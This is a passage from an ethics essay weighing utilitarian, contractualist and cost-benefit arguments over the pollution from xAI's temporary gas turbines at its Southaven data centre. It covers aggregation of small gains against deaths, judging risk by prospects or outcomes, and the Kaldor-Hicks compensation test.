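The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. Premises 1 to 3 show at most that the facility does more good than harm, but premise 4 permits only the option that produces the greatest total. An option can do much more good than harm without being the best one available. For example, a doctor who saves a patient from an infection by amputating a leg leaves the patient much better off than no treatment would. But no utilitarian would defend the doctor if antibiotics would have saved both the patient and the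 leg.

A defender could close the gap by making premise 2 stricter, so that no other feasible option would do more good. This is better than weakening premise 4 to permit anything that does more good than harm, which would excuse the doctor too. The weakened premise also wouldn't be utilitarian, and utilitarianism is supposed to give the appeal to the greater good its authority.

### How large the benefits are

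The claim that AI brings very large benefits is the easiest to support. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month (*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, 2025). The average among users was about $98. Across roughly 82 million users, this comes to $97 billion for 2024, most of which doesn't show up in GDP because people pay little or nothing for the tools. AI is now far more capable and has many more users, so a current figure would presumably be higher.

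The estimated emission savings are also substantial. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what it expects data centres to emit. The agency warned that nothing currently guarantees such adoption. The savings would come largely from software that makes power grids, factories and vehicles more efficient, so the operator of a chatbot can't automatically claim a share of them.

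A utilitarian would also subtract the harm that AI causes or helps people do, such as lost jobs or fraud. The net benefit is very uncertain, and some people who expect AI to be dangerous think it is negative. If they are right, the argument fails even if the turbines are clean. But suppose they are wrong and AI's total net benefit is enormous.

### What one facility adds

Even an enormous total benefit is a poor measure of what the world would lose if one company ran its turbines differently. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by a flood. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save all of them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, someone else will take your place on the platform. Joining the four would save no additional lives, because the miners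 survive either way, and the ten other people would die. Crediting each rescuer with 25 lives, a quarter of the hundred, would wrongly make joining seem better than saving the ten.

Dividing AI's benefits among its data centres makes the same mistake. Someone who would want $98 to go without any chatbot for a month might accept a few cents to switch from Grok to a rival. The thousands of jobs Reeves cites come from a $20 billion investment, and they would still exist if the turbines had catalysts.

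The security argument has the same weakness, though less obviously. Stanley describes Grok as "one of just three" AI models suited to mission-critical work on classified networks. This shows that Grok is valuable, but also that the military has two others. The relevant loss is therefore one of three such models, or some of Grok's computing power. That could still be serious in wartime. Stanley says that Grok's government version has features no other leading model offers, and a military with only two suppliers is worse off if one of them fails. To estimate the loss properly, we would also need to know how much of Southaven's electricity the military's work requires. If it requires a tenth, the security argument supports running about a tenth of the turbines.

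xAI has a decent reply about rivals. Its brief says that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so the computing that customers would switch to may depend on the same turbines. And if computing power is scarce everywhere, nobody steps onto the platform when xAI steps off. How much the facility adds therefore depends on how much spare capacity there is elsewhere, which changes from month to month.

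### The test of alternatives

The requirement that no other option would do more good has a simple mathematical form. For each option, let B be its benefit after paying for equipment and H its harm, both compared with building nothing. Running the plant as proposed (option a) produces the greatest total only if, for every feasible alternative x,

B(a) − H(a) ≥ B(x) − H(x)

Rearranging gives

B(a) − B(x) ≥ H(a) − H(x)

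The dirtier option's extra benefit over a cleaner one must be at least as large as the extra harm it does. The company must pass this test against every alternative it could have chosen, including cleaner equipment, fewer turbines, a different site or a later start.

A hypothetical plant brings $2,000 million in benefits a year and does $60 million of harm. It passes the crude test of doing more good than harm, with a net benefit of $1,940 million. Catalytic controls would cost $15 million a year and cut the harm to $10 million, raising the net benefit to $1,975 million. Leaving the controls off saves $15 million but does $50 million of extra harm, so a utilitarian would have to condemn that choice, even though the plant does 33 times as much good as harm even without controls.

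Raising the benefit to $2 trillion wouldn't strengthen the case for running the plant without the controls, because the plant powers the same computing either way. Describing what AI will do for medicine therefore isn't enough to answer complaints about exhaust.

### What controls cost, and what time is worth

Real catalysts seem to cost about as much as the invented ones. In a 1999 study for the US Department of Energy, the consultancy Onsite Sycom estimated that selective catalytic reduction cost about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 25-megawatt turbine, and more than twice that for a 5-megawatt one. Prices in general have roughly doubled since then. At 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, controls on 500 megawatts of turbines running all year would cost nearly $18 million.

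That figure spreads the price of the equipment over many years. If a company used the catalysts for one year and scrapped them, the annual cost would be eight or nine times higher, or very roughly $150 million, judging by Qiang and colleagues' ratios of benefits to costs, which fall from about 1.5 over 30 years to 0.18 over one. So if the turbines really are temporary, and the company can't move the catalysts with them to the next site, the health benefits might not justify the expense. The NAACP's lawyers complain of "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan", and if xAI does replace each departing turbine with another, the site needs controls for as long as turbines run there, and the one-year calculation doesn't apply.

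In either case, the expense is small compared with what the computing earns. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in December 2025 that an AI cloud business brings in $10–12 million a year per megawatt, which is about $15 million a day for 500 megawatts. A year of controls would cost the company a little over one day's revenue, or about ten days' if it threw the equipment away afterwards.

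The defender's best reply uses the same figure, which implies that delay is extremely expensive. If waiting for catalysts held up 500 megawatts of computing for a month, the lost revenue would be over $450 million, several times Cork and Dominici's estimate of a year's health damage from Vantage. Waiting for a permit could cost even more. xAI's subsidiary applied for a permit for its permanent Southaven plant in August 2025 and received it the following March, and leaving the first 495 megawatts idle for that long would have cost around $3 billion. A grid connection can take years. Coleman describes an electricity system in which too little gets built because so many officials and courts can stop a project, and in which more than 80% of proposed renewable projects are withdrawn before they get permission to connect.

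Revenue is a poor measure of well-being, however. Some of what Grok earns in its extra months would otherwise have gone to its competitors, and that part is not a gain to the world as a whole. But users often gain more from a service than they pay for it. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and any estimate of what a month is worth should have a very wide range.

There is also an option that the appeal to time overlooks. The company can start the turbines, order the catalysts and fit them when they arrive. Suppose that in the invented example delivery takes three months, and that the fitting requires no long shutdown. The first year then looks like this, in millions of dollars:

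| Option | Benefit after costs | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run without controls all year | 2,000 | 60 | 1,940 |
| Run with controls from the first day, if they are in stock | 1,985 | 10 | 1,975 |
| Wait three months for controls, then start | 1,485 | 7.5 | 1,477.5 |
| Start at once, fit controls after three months | 1,985 | 22.5 | 1,962.5 |

The defender is right that waiting is a bad idea. But installing the controls late is still better than never installing them, so the value of saving time justifies running turbines without controls only until the controls are available.

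On the NAACP's figures, xAI would have trouble meeting this condition. By mid-April 2026, more than eight months after construction began, the site had 33 turbines, six of them added since early March, and only the 14 smallest had adequate controls for smog-forming pollution. Catalysts are practical for this kind of machine, because a county permit requires them on 15 turbines at xAI's sister site in Tennessee, and some of the Southaven turbines are the same model. The permanent Southaven plant, with its own controls, would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the first 27 temporary turbines could emit about 1,730. To meet the condition, xAI would have to show that it could not have got catalysts for the other 19 turbines any sooner, or that they would have cost more than they were worth.

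### Whether the harm is smaller

In total, the plant's harm is probably smaller than its benefit. The published health estimate of $30–44 million a year covers the permanent plant, but the temporary fleet is much dirtier. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) puts the fleet's potential emissions of nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons a year, about twelve times those of the permanent plant. Even if these emissions made the health damage several times larger, and noise added to it, the total would be well short of the billions of dollars that the site's computing could earn.

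For the comparison to be consistent, anyone who credits the plant with a share of AI's worldwide benefits should also count against it a share of the worldwide harm from AI's power supply, including the climate damage that makes up most of Muller's total.

A utilitarian should also count the effect on other companies. Many developers are short of grid power, so if xAI can skip permits because AI is important, its competitors will want to do the same, and some of them will build where far more people live downwind. Letting one company skip permits could then do many times the harm of one plant. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice makes a version of this objection in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*, warning of communities becoming sacrifice zones "so companies can build and profit from data centers quicker." There may be good precedents too. Coleman's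 complaint about vetoes applies equally to the transmission lines and wind farms that would make the turbines unnecessary, so a utilitarian has reason to want faster approvals for those.

### When the benefits are astronomical

Some people expect AI to do far more than provide useful software, and if they're right, the local harm can look negligible. About 170,000 people die in the world each day, or nearly two every second. If AI will one day end death from disease and old age, a plant that brought that day forward by two seconds would save three or four lives, more than the two or three deaths a year that the estimate for Southaven's permanent plant implies.

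Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how far this reasoning can go. It supposes that our descendants could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and use the energy of its stars to run computers that simulate human minds. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of about 10²⁹ potential lives. An action's expected benefit is its chance of success multiplied by the value of success, so even a one in 10²⁰ chance of bringing settlement forward by a second would be worth a billion lives. On these numbers, no amount of exhaust in Mississippi could outweigh the expected benefit.

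Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing the risk of human extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of it. By Bostrom's calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, settling the galaxies a year sooner would not justify raising the risk by one in a billion. Anyone who cites these stakes to defend fast-built turbines would therefore first have to show, to within one part in a billion, that training AI faster does not make extinction more likely, and nobody can show that.

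This is a general difficulty with tiny probabilities. If the chances that the plant helps and that it hurts are both around one in 10²⁰, nobody has evidence to show which is larger, and the answer depends entirely on that. Some philosophers also think it is irrational to let tiny chances of vast rewards decide what we do, since anyone could then win any argument by promising a large enough reward. Others accept letting such chances decide because the alternatives also have strange consequences.

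The argument also has to show that the alternatives would lose some of the astronomical benefit. If the plant with catalysts trains the same model on the same day, that benefit is the same either way, and the choice is between saving $15 million and preventing some deaths. If the catalysts would cause a delay, even two seconds might matter, but so would any other short delay, such as a longer lunch break for the engineers. A laboratory working on AI safety, a rival data centre with a grid connection and a school in Southaven also each have some chance of affecting what happens in a million years, so having such an effect isn't enough to settle which of them should give way.

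Finally, the people who supply these estimates usually want to build something. In a database of over 16,000 large projects, Bent Flyvbjerg found that 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. Honest errors can have a similar effect. Suppose five companies each consider a plant that would do slightly more harm than good, and each has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 67%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one of several people can act alone, the one who acts tends to be the one who has overestimated the benefits most. The Defense Department is separate from xAI, and its view of what it needs in a war deserves some weight, but it doesn't breathe the exhaust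 either. The sensible response is to discount the estimates and ask for one from somebody with no stake in the plant.

### The argument at its strongest

Much depends on what "feasible" means. A state official might truthfully say that if Mississippi insists on catalysts, the company will build somewhere else without them. The official can then choose only between a dirty plant in Mississippi and a dirty plant elsewhere, and could reasonably choose the one that brings jobs to the state. The company can't use the same reasoning, because it could fit the catalysts.

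In lectures given in 1991, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not go home unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. A friend could give the parents the same advice, but it is outrageous coming from the kidnapper, because the kidnapper is the one keeping the child from going home. Similarly, the argument that no cleaner option exists is much weaker when it comes from a company that has simply decided not to buy one.

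So the strongest case is one where the company has no such choice. Suppose the armed forces depend on one site's computing during a war, every comparable data centre is full, and the grid connection is two years away. The company ordered catalysts at the start, but the manufacturer can't deliver them until spring. The company will fit each one as it arrives, and in the meantime it runs only as many turbines as the work requires. An independent review finds that far more people would die if the site shut down until spring than will die from the exhaust.

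In this case the benefits are real, they depend on these turbines, and they exceed the harm. The argument now justifies running the turbines until spring, but it would have to be made again if the catalysts were late. A neighbour who still thinks it wrong to run them has to deny premise 4 and explain why it can be wrong to do what produces the greatest total well-being, since there is no cheaper filter or inflated forecast to point to.

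## Small gains to many against large losses to a few

Suppose the company has looked honestly for cleaner options and found none, and the plant's total benefits still outweigh its total harms. A neighbour with a weak heart might answer that this is no comfort to her, since she breathes the exhaust and the gains go to people she will never meet. The utilitarian calculation includes her loss in full, but she objects to weighing that loss against other people's gains.

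### The separateness of persons

Having a tooth pulled makes sense because the person who endures an hour of pain is also spared months of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were parts of one large person. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," he wrote. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that when one person suffers for the sake of others, only those others benefit, not the person who suffers or some larger being that includes them all.

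*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes an older version of this idea from C. S. Lewis. If two people sitting together each have a toothache of intensity x, we can say that the room contains 2x of pain, but nobody in it feels 2x.

Utilitarians can accept all of this. Nobody suffers two deaths either, yet most people think two deaths are worse than one. Utilitarians can add up harms to different people without supposing that anyone experiences the total. Parfit gave their reason in his 1978 essay *Innumerate Ethics*: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

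Parfit also distinguished compensating a loss from outweighing it. A nurse in a crowded emergency department leaves a man with a broken wrist in pain while she treats a stroke patient. The stroke patient's recovery doesn't compensate the man for his wait, because it does nothing for him. But it outweighs his extra pain, and he would be unreasonable to complain. So the separateness of people can't rule out every trade-off between them.

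In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit went further and argued that people are less separate than they seem. On his view, a person's survival over time consists only of links such as memory and intention, which come in degrees. If nothing more unites a single life, perhaps the boundary between two lives matters less as well. But the same view can also count against imposing losses on one person to benefit another. If a woman of seventy is only loosely connected to her twenty-year-old self, it may be unfair to burden the younger woman even for the older one's benefit. It would then be harder still to justify burdening a resident of Southaven for the benefit of a chatbot user in Oslo, with whom the resident shares no memories at all.

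The nurse's decision seems fair because the stroke patient has more at stake than the man with the injured wrist. But with a data centre, each person who gains may have far less at stake than the neighbour who loses.

### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known example of this kind. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and crushed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but he will be in agony until the match ends. Scanlon asks whether the right choice depends on how many people are watching, one million or a hundred million. He concludes that it doesn't, and that the station should rescue Jones immediately.

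A utilitarian has to say that whether to rescue Jones depends on how many people are watching. If an hour of his agony is ten million times as bad as one viewer missing fifteen minutes of football, then on this view the station should rescue him if nine million people are watching but not if eleven million are.

On Scanlon's account, the station must be able to justify its choice to each person separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, his theory holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. People may reject a principle only because of how it affects them personally. A viewer can complain about missing part of the match but can't add everyone else's disappointment to that complaint. Jones's complaint is stronger than any single viewer's, so the station must help him.

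In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon regrets the name "contractualism", because the theory doesn't depend on any agreement, and concedes that his formulation of it has "some serious problems". He still thinks being able to justify our actions to others is central to morality.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can raise the same problem as the transmitter room. Suppose the exhaust from a plant causes three expected deaths a year, close to the estimate for Southaven's permanent turbines, and an analyst puts the value of a statistical life at $13 million. The deaths then count as a cost of $39 million a year. Now suppose 39 million people use the plant's computing, and each gets $1 a year of benefit from it, perhaps because a chatbot replies a little sooner. Their combined benefit equals the cost assigned to the deaths, and with one more user it would exceed that cost.

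It is hard to see who could cite that sum to the neighbours as a reason to keep the plant open. Each user could say only that closing it would cost them about eight cents a month. Nobody holds the whole $39 million. If somebody collected it, it might pay for catalysts twice over, or for a hospital ward, and would then help people with a great deal at stake. While the users keep their dollars, the $39 million is only the total of very small gains to very many people.

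The same problem arises when a utilitarian measures well-being instead of dollars. If each of the three deaths takes away twelve years of life, the total loss is about 19 million minutes. A plant that gave each of the 39 million users an extra half-minute of happy life would more than make up for that loss.

Utilitarians reply that small gains still count. If a one-dollar gain to one user matters, then the same gain to 39 million users should matter 39 million times as much. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain why these gains count when we are choosing between two chatbots but not when someone's life is at stake.

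### Headaches, ankles and speed limits

The utilitarian philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that the sum of small gains to many people is a reason to accept large losses to a few, and that most of us already behave as if it were. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he defends the claim that if the number of mild headaches were large enough, though still finite, it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent them.

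The argument starts from the claim that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on through broken and sprained ankles to headaches. "Less bad than" seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is less bad than B and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C. If it is, one death is less bad than some very large number of headaches.

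To reject the conclusion, we have to reject a step in the argument. One could claim that death is so bad that no number of lesser injuries could be worse. Norcross replies that we should then let the entire population of the universe be severely mutilated to save one life, which hardly anyone believes. The other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive. But then a driver choosing among three tracks could find that each is worse than one of the others, leaving no permissible choice.

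It is hard to find a weak step in the argument, but it doesn't specify how many more people each step requires. If there are twenty steps and each needs a thousand times as many people as the one before, the headaches outweigh the death only when 10⁶⁰ people have them, and that many people will never exist. So we could accept the whole chain and still deny that 39 million dollars' worth of convenience outweighs three deaths.

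In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross compares one death with five million moderate headaches that each last a whole day. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since that risk would kill about five of them. Most people would also rather run that risk than have such a headache. If both judgements are right, one death is better than the five million headaches.

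The other half of *Comparing Harms* is about speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet few people think it is wrong to have no such limit. Norcross considers and rejects eight possible moral differences between going without the limit and killing someone to prevent headaches. Not knowing who the victims of faster traffic are makes no difference, because a governor who bombed a city to avoid finding out who had survived a disaster there would be as guilty as one who listed the survivors and shot them. Nor did all the victims choose the risk or share in the benefits of driving, since faster cars burn more fuel and the extra particles kill some people who never go near a car.

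Those people are in much the same position as a data centre's neighbours, so the comparison is relevant, but it is weaker than Norcross suggests. Someone who drives 50 miles a day saves ten minutes a day by driving at 60 mph rather than 50. Over forty years that comes to about a hundred days, which is a serious benefit to one person, whereas a dollar a year comes to $40. We can accept the speed limit because of what each driver gains over a lifetime, without accepting that trivial gains to separate people can together outweigh a death.

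Norcross is right that most of us tolerate the deaths from exhaust, but that may only show that we don't think about them much. When American legislators did think about them, they passed laws that led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating notes that environmental and safety rules in the United States commonly require more precaution than an efficient balance of costs and benefits would, and defends them by arguing that avoiding serious harm takes priority over providing benefits.

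### Counting only the claims that come close

Refusing ever to add claims together also causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with five swimmers on one rock and one on the other. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, so it seems the lifeguard might as well toss a coin. Scanlon answers that the lone swimmer's claim balances one of the other five, and the remaining four break the tie.

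Breaking ties doesn't help when the claims are slightly unequal. Parfit compares one person in agony for a hundred years with a million people who are each in agony for one day less. The one person has the strongest complaint, but sparing that person and leaving the million to suffer seems absurd.

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements. On this view, many smaller claims can outweigh a large one only if each is close enough to it in seriousness. Frances Kamm developed the idea, and *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) turned it into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle, we should add up the claims on each side, leaving out any that are too weak compared with the strongest claim they compete with, and help the side with the larger total. Saving enough people from life as permanent invalids can therefore outweigh saving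 one person from death, but curing very minor ailments cannot, however many people have them.

To decide whether a weaker claim is close enough to a stronger one to count, Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests imagining that the person with the weaker claim could choose between them. We can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of both legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let a stranger die to save a dollar. The dollar claims are therefore excluded before any claims are added up, whether there are 39 million of them or 39 billion.

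This gives the answer many people want, but it is hard to state consistently. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) shows that versions of the view break very plausible rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a death has a strength of 100, the loss of a hand 30 and a broken ankle 8. A claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the claim we test it against. Group A is a thousand people with broken ankles, and group B is 200 people who will each lose a hand. All the claims count, and group A's total is larger, at 8,000 to 6,000.

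If group A also includes one person who is about to die, its case should be stronger. But if we test every claim against the strongest one on either side, the addition makes A lose. A broken ankle no longer counts, because its 8 is less than a quarter of the dying person's 100, so A's total drops to 100 and B wins.

We could instead test each claim only against the strongest claim on the other side. A's broken ankles would then still count, and A would win by 8,100 to 6,000. But suppose B also has a thousand people with broken ankles. Their injuries would count for nothing because they would be compared with a death in A, while identical injuries in A would count in full. If we left out the ankles on both sides, as fairness seems to require, B would win by 6,000 to 100.

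Joe Horton's objection is about risk. Suppose a drug cures migraines but kills one patient in a million. A doctor with a single patient should presumably prescribe it if the patient wants it. If ten million doctors each do so, about ten patients die to spare the others a migraine, which supporters of limited aggregation say we may not allow. Yet it is hard to say that any of the doctors did wrong. In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Horton concludes from an argument like this that we should always add up everyone's gains and losses. The survey *Partial aggregation in ethics* (2021) finds unsolved problems in every version of limited aggregation. Mann's *The relevance view* defends limited aggregation against Tomlin.

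Tomlin's puzzles arise only with a particular mixture of claims, which the simple conflict between deaths and convenience doesn't contain. Horton's puzzle is more worrying here, because a power plant also exposes very many people to a very small risk.

### What the computing is for

If limited aggregation is roughly right, we can't judge whether a plant's exhaust is justified without knowing what its electricity is used for. However many people enjoy faster replies and better holiday photographs, those benefits can't outweigh three deaths. But if the computing helps researchers find a treatment that saves thirty lives a year, those thirty people have claims as strong as the neighbours', and there are more of them. Lost jobs fall somewhere between these two cases. Many of us could sympathise with someone who cared more about keeping their livelihood than about a stranger's small risk of illness,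 but probably not with someone who cared more about it than about a stranger's life.

The test doesn't always favour the neighbours. If the plant really does save lives, the test also excludes any of their claims that are too weak to count beside a death. A few nights of broken sleep might then count for nothing, even if ten thousand people had them, whereas a utilitarian would at least include them in the total.

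A single data centre may run both a cancer research project and a cartoon generator, and its owner will naturally cite the cancer project to justify the pollution. But only the marginal benefit counts, which is the benefit that would be lost if the company switched off its dirtiest turbines. The company would presumably drop the cartoons first, so the cancer project doesn't justify running those turbines. If it would drop the cancer project first, it can't claim to value that research very highly.

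One way for small gains to become large ones is for a government to tax the users' dollars and spend them on clinics. The plant would then indirectly save lives, and its defenders could point to the people it saved, but they would have to show that the tax and the clinics exist.

### Before or after the event

Nobody knows which three people will die, and each resident faces only a small extra risk. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge that risk by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what eventually happens to them (*ex post*).

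The plant is hard to justify if we judge it by outcomes. With three expected deaths a year, the chance that at least one person dies is about 95%, and whoever dies will have lost far more than any user gained. But the same reasoning seems to forbid almost everything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a careful driver accidentally kills Bob, who is walking his dog. A ban on driving would have saved Bob, and nobody else would have lost as much from the ban as he lost from the accident. Driving is easy to defend if we judge it by Bob's prospects beforehand, because he had a tiny chance of being killed and could expect a lifetime of benefits from cars.

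Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging a policy by each person's prospects. In the main example, which Rüger sets out in detail, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. If perfect health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 9.99 (0.999 × 10). Anyone choosing for a single child would pick the risky vaccine, whichever child it was. Afterwards we could tell each family that we did what was best for their child, given what we knew. We couldn't say this if we had known from the start which children would die.

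The $39 million sum looks much better from this point of view, provided the same people bear the risk and receive the dollar. Three deaths among 39 million people is a risk of 1 in 13 million each. At $13 million a life, that risk is worth $1. If every user breathed an equal share of the exhaust and got $2 of benefit, each would come out a dollar ahead, and on Frick's view none could reasonably complain, even though three of them would still be likely to die.

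In Southaven, the people who bear the risks aren't the ones who get the benefits. The permanent plant would raise PM2.5 in the most exposed communities by 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter. At the rate Cork and Dominici use for Virginia, this adds about 1 in 29,000 to a resident's yearly risk of death, a harm valued at around $450. A resident who gets $1 of convenience in return is clearly worse off, even before anyone has died. She also has a stronger complaint than any user would have if the plant closed. Judging a plant by people's prospects is usually the more permissive approach, but it doesn't justify imposing risks on one group for the benefit of another.

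The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and gets nothing from air travel, is killed by falling debris. A defender of flying might reply that Jeb benefits from a broader rule that lets people live as they choose, even when this puts others at slight risk. Residents of Southaven likewise benefit from living in a country where people can build power plants. But they could reasonably insist that the rule require builders to take affordable precautions and not keep building near the same people.

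### Objections to judging by prospects

In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) describes a dilemma for Scanlon's followers. If they judge policies by outcomes, they can't justify the risks of most public policy. If they judge only by prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. Southaven shows that judging by prospects can lead to different advice from cost-benefit analysis when the risks are uneven, although both lead to much the same advice when everyone faces the same risks and gains.

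Rüger objects that prospects depend too much on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which have thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the thick boxes, which will leave 25 people slightly disfigured, or at the ordinary one, which will kill the person inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, Frick and Scanlon would both have you save her. If the boxes are painted opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. If disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5 out of 10, shooting at the thick boxes gives each hostage an expected 9.52, and shooting at the ordinary box gives each 9.62. Frick's view then implies that you should let one person die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury. Rüger finds it incredible that painting the boxes could make such a difference.

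Something similar could happen near a power plant, because air pollution is more dangerous for people with weak hearts or lungs. If a company surveyed the neighbourhood, it might find a few hundred residents whose risk is many times the average, and their complaints would be correspondingly stronger. If it never looked, everyone would seem to face the same small risk. Frick allows decision-makers to remain ignorant when finding out would cost too much, but a company shouldn't be able to improve its moral position by not asking. Steuwer avoids this problem in *One by one* by discounting a harm only for objective risk, so that ignorance about who is vulnerable doesn't weaken anybody's complaint.

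Judging a plant by each person's prospects can also rule out plants that save far more people than they kill. Suppose a plant's computing leads to a treatment that saves a hundred lives a year in a country of 300 million. Each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 3 million, about a hundredth of the risk the plant adds for its most exposed neighbours. If we satisfy the strongest individual claim, we reject the plant to protect perhaps three people, and the hundred whom the treatment would have saved die.

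In a case from Frick with the same structure, a mining company can rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred other miners. Frick says it should rescue Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With a thousand other miners, the expected saving is twenty lives, and Frick admits that here the view "goes too far" and has to be supplemented by a principle about total well-being. Public health has the same conflict between helping those most at risk and saving the most people. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks that judging prospects explains many of our reactions to this conflict, but possibly not all.

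So neither method is acceptable on its own. A sensible official would use both and be most suspicious of a plant that fails both, such as one that kills three neighbours for the sake of convenience.

### The same neighbourhood again

Kamm describes two ambulance policies. In the first, a city lets its ambulances speed, knowing that this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that policy. But they don't accept the second, which forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road whenever braking would cost the lives of the five patients inside. By then the victim is a particular person whom the driver can see.

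A neighbourhood near a power plant falls between the two. Officials can't name the people who will die, but they know which streets will bear most of the added risk. The residents can't regard this as a fair lottery, because people who live elsewhere were never exposed to the same risk.

Repetition makes this worse. Even the firmest opponents of aggregation, who object to adding one person's losses to another's, accept adding up the losses of a single person. A regulator assessing Southaven's 41 permanent turbines one at a time would find that each adds roughly 1 in 1.2 million to the yearly risk of the most exposed residents, worth about $11. But those residents breathe the exhaust of all 41. Over thirty years, their combined risk comes to about one in a thousand, and any other polluters nearby add to it. A regulator who takes the separateness of persons seriously should therefore work out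 each resident's total risk before approving another turbine.

For someone who judges by prospects, compensation could also remedy a burden of that size. If the company paid each of the most exposed residents somewhat more than $450 a year, those residents might be better off overall.

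## Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is paid

A project can pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis even if nobody pays the neighbours that $450 or any other amount. The test is only whether the winners could afford to pay. Economists adopted this rule in 1939, in an argument about the price of bread.

### From Pareto to Kaldor and Hicks

Under the older and stricter standard, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Economists of the 1930s liked this standard because it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, which many of them had come to consider unscientific. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. We can identify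 a Pareto improvement by reading each thermometer separately and checking that at least one has risen and none has fallen.

Hardly any public decision is a Pareto improvement. Hicks pointed out that almost every economic reform changes prices, and so hurts either buyers or sellers. A power plant that cured a thousand patients and kept one neighbour awake would not be a Pareto improvement. It wouldn't be a mistake by Pareto's standard either, because the standard can't be used to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others.

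Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this in a short note in 1939. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Kaldor was answering Roy Harrod, who had discussed Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but cost landlords some of their rent. Harrod thought we could call this a gain for the whole community only if we treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that this assumption was unnecessary. If the people who gained from cheaper bread could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off, he argued, the country had become more productive, and whether to pay the landlords was a separate, political question.

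Hicks adopted the test but was uneasy about leaving the losers unpaid. He wrote that past reforms had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He didn't think that losers always deserve compensation, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for paying the people it hurt, and to count the costs of making the payments. Modern analysts still use the test but mostly don't follow this advice.

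Hicks also mentioned a "hard-boiled" view, on which losers deserve nothing because they should have allowed for the risk. This view is fair to a firm whose rival invents a better machine, but much less fair to a family in Southaven who bought their house years before anyone thought of putting a trailer-mounted power plant nearby.

### Passing the test in both directions

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test. A change can pass it, and once the change is made, reversing it can pass too.

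Suppose a dam supplies a data-centre company and a town. Under plan A, it produces two units of electricity for the company and one of water for the town. Under plan B, it produces one unit of electricity for the company and two of water for the town. The company needs some water for cooling and the town needs some electricity, so each would rather have one unit of each than two units of either.

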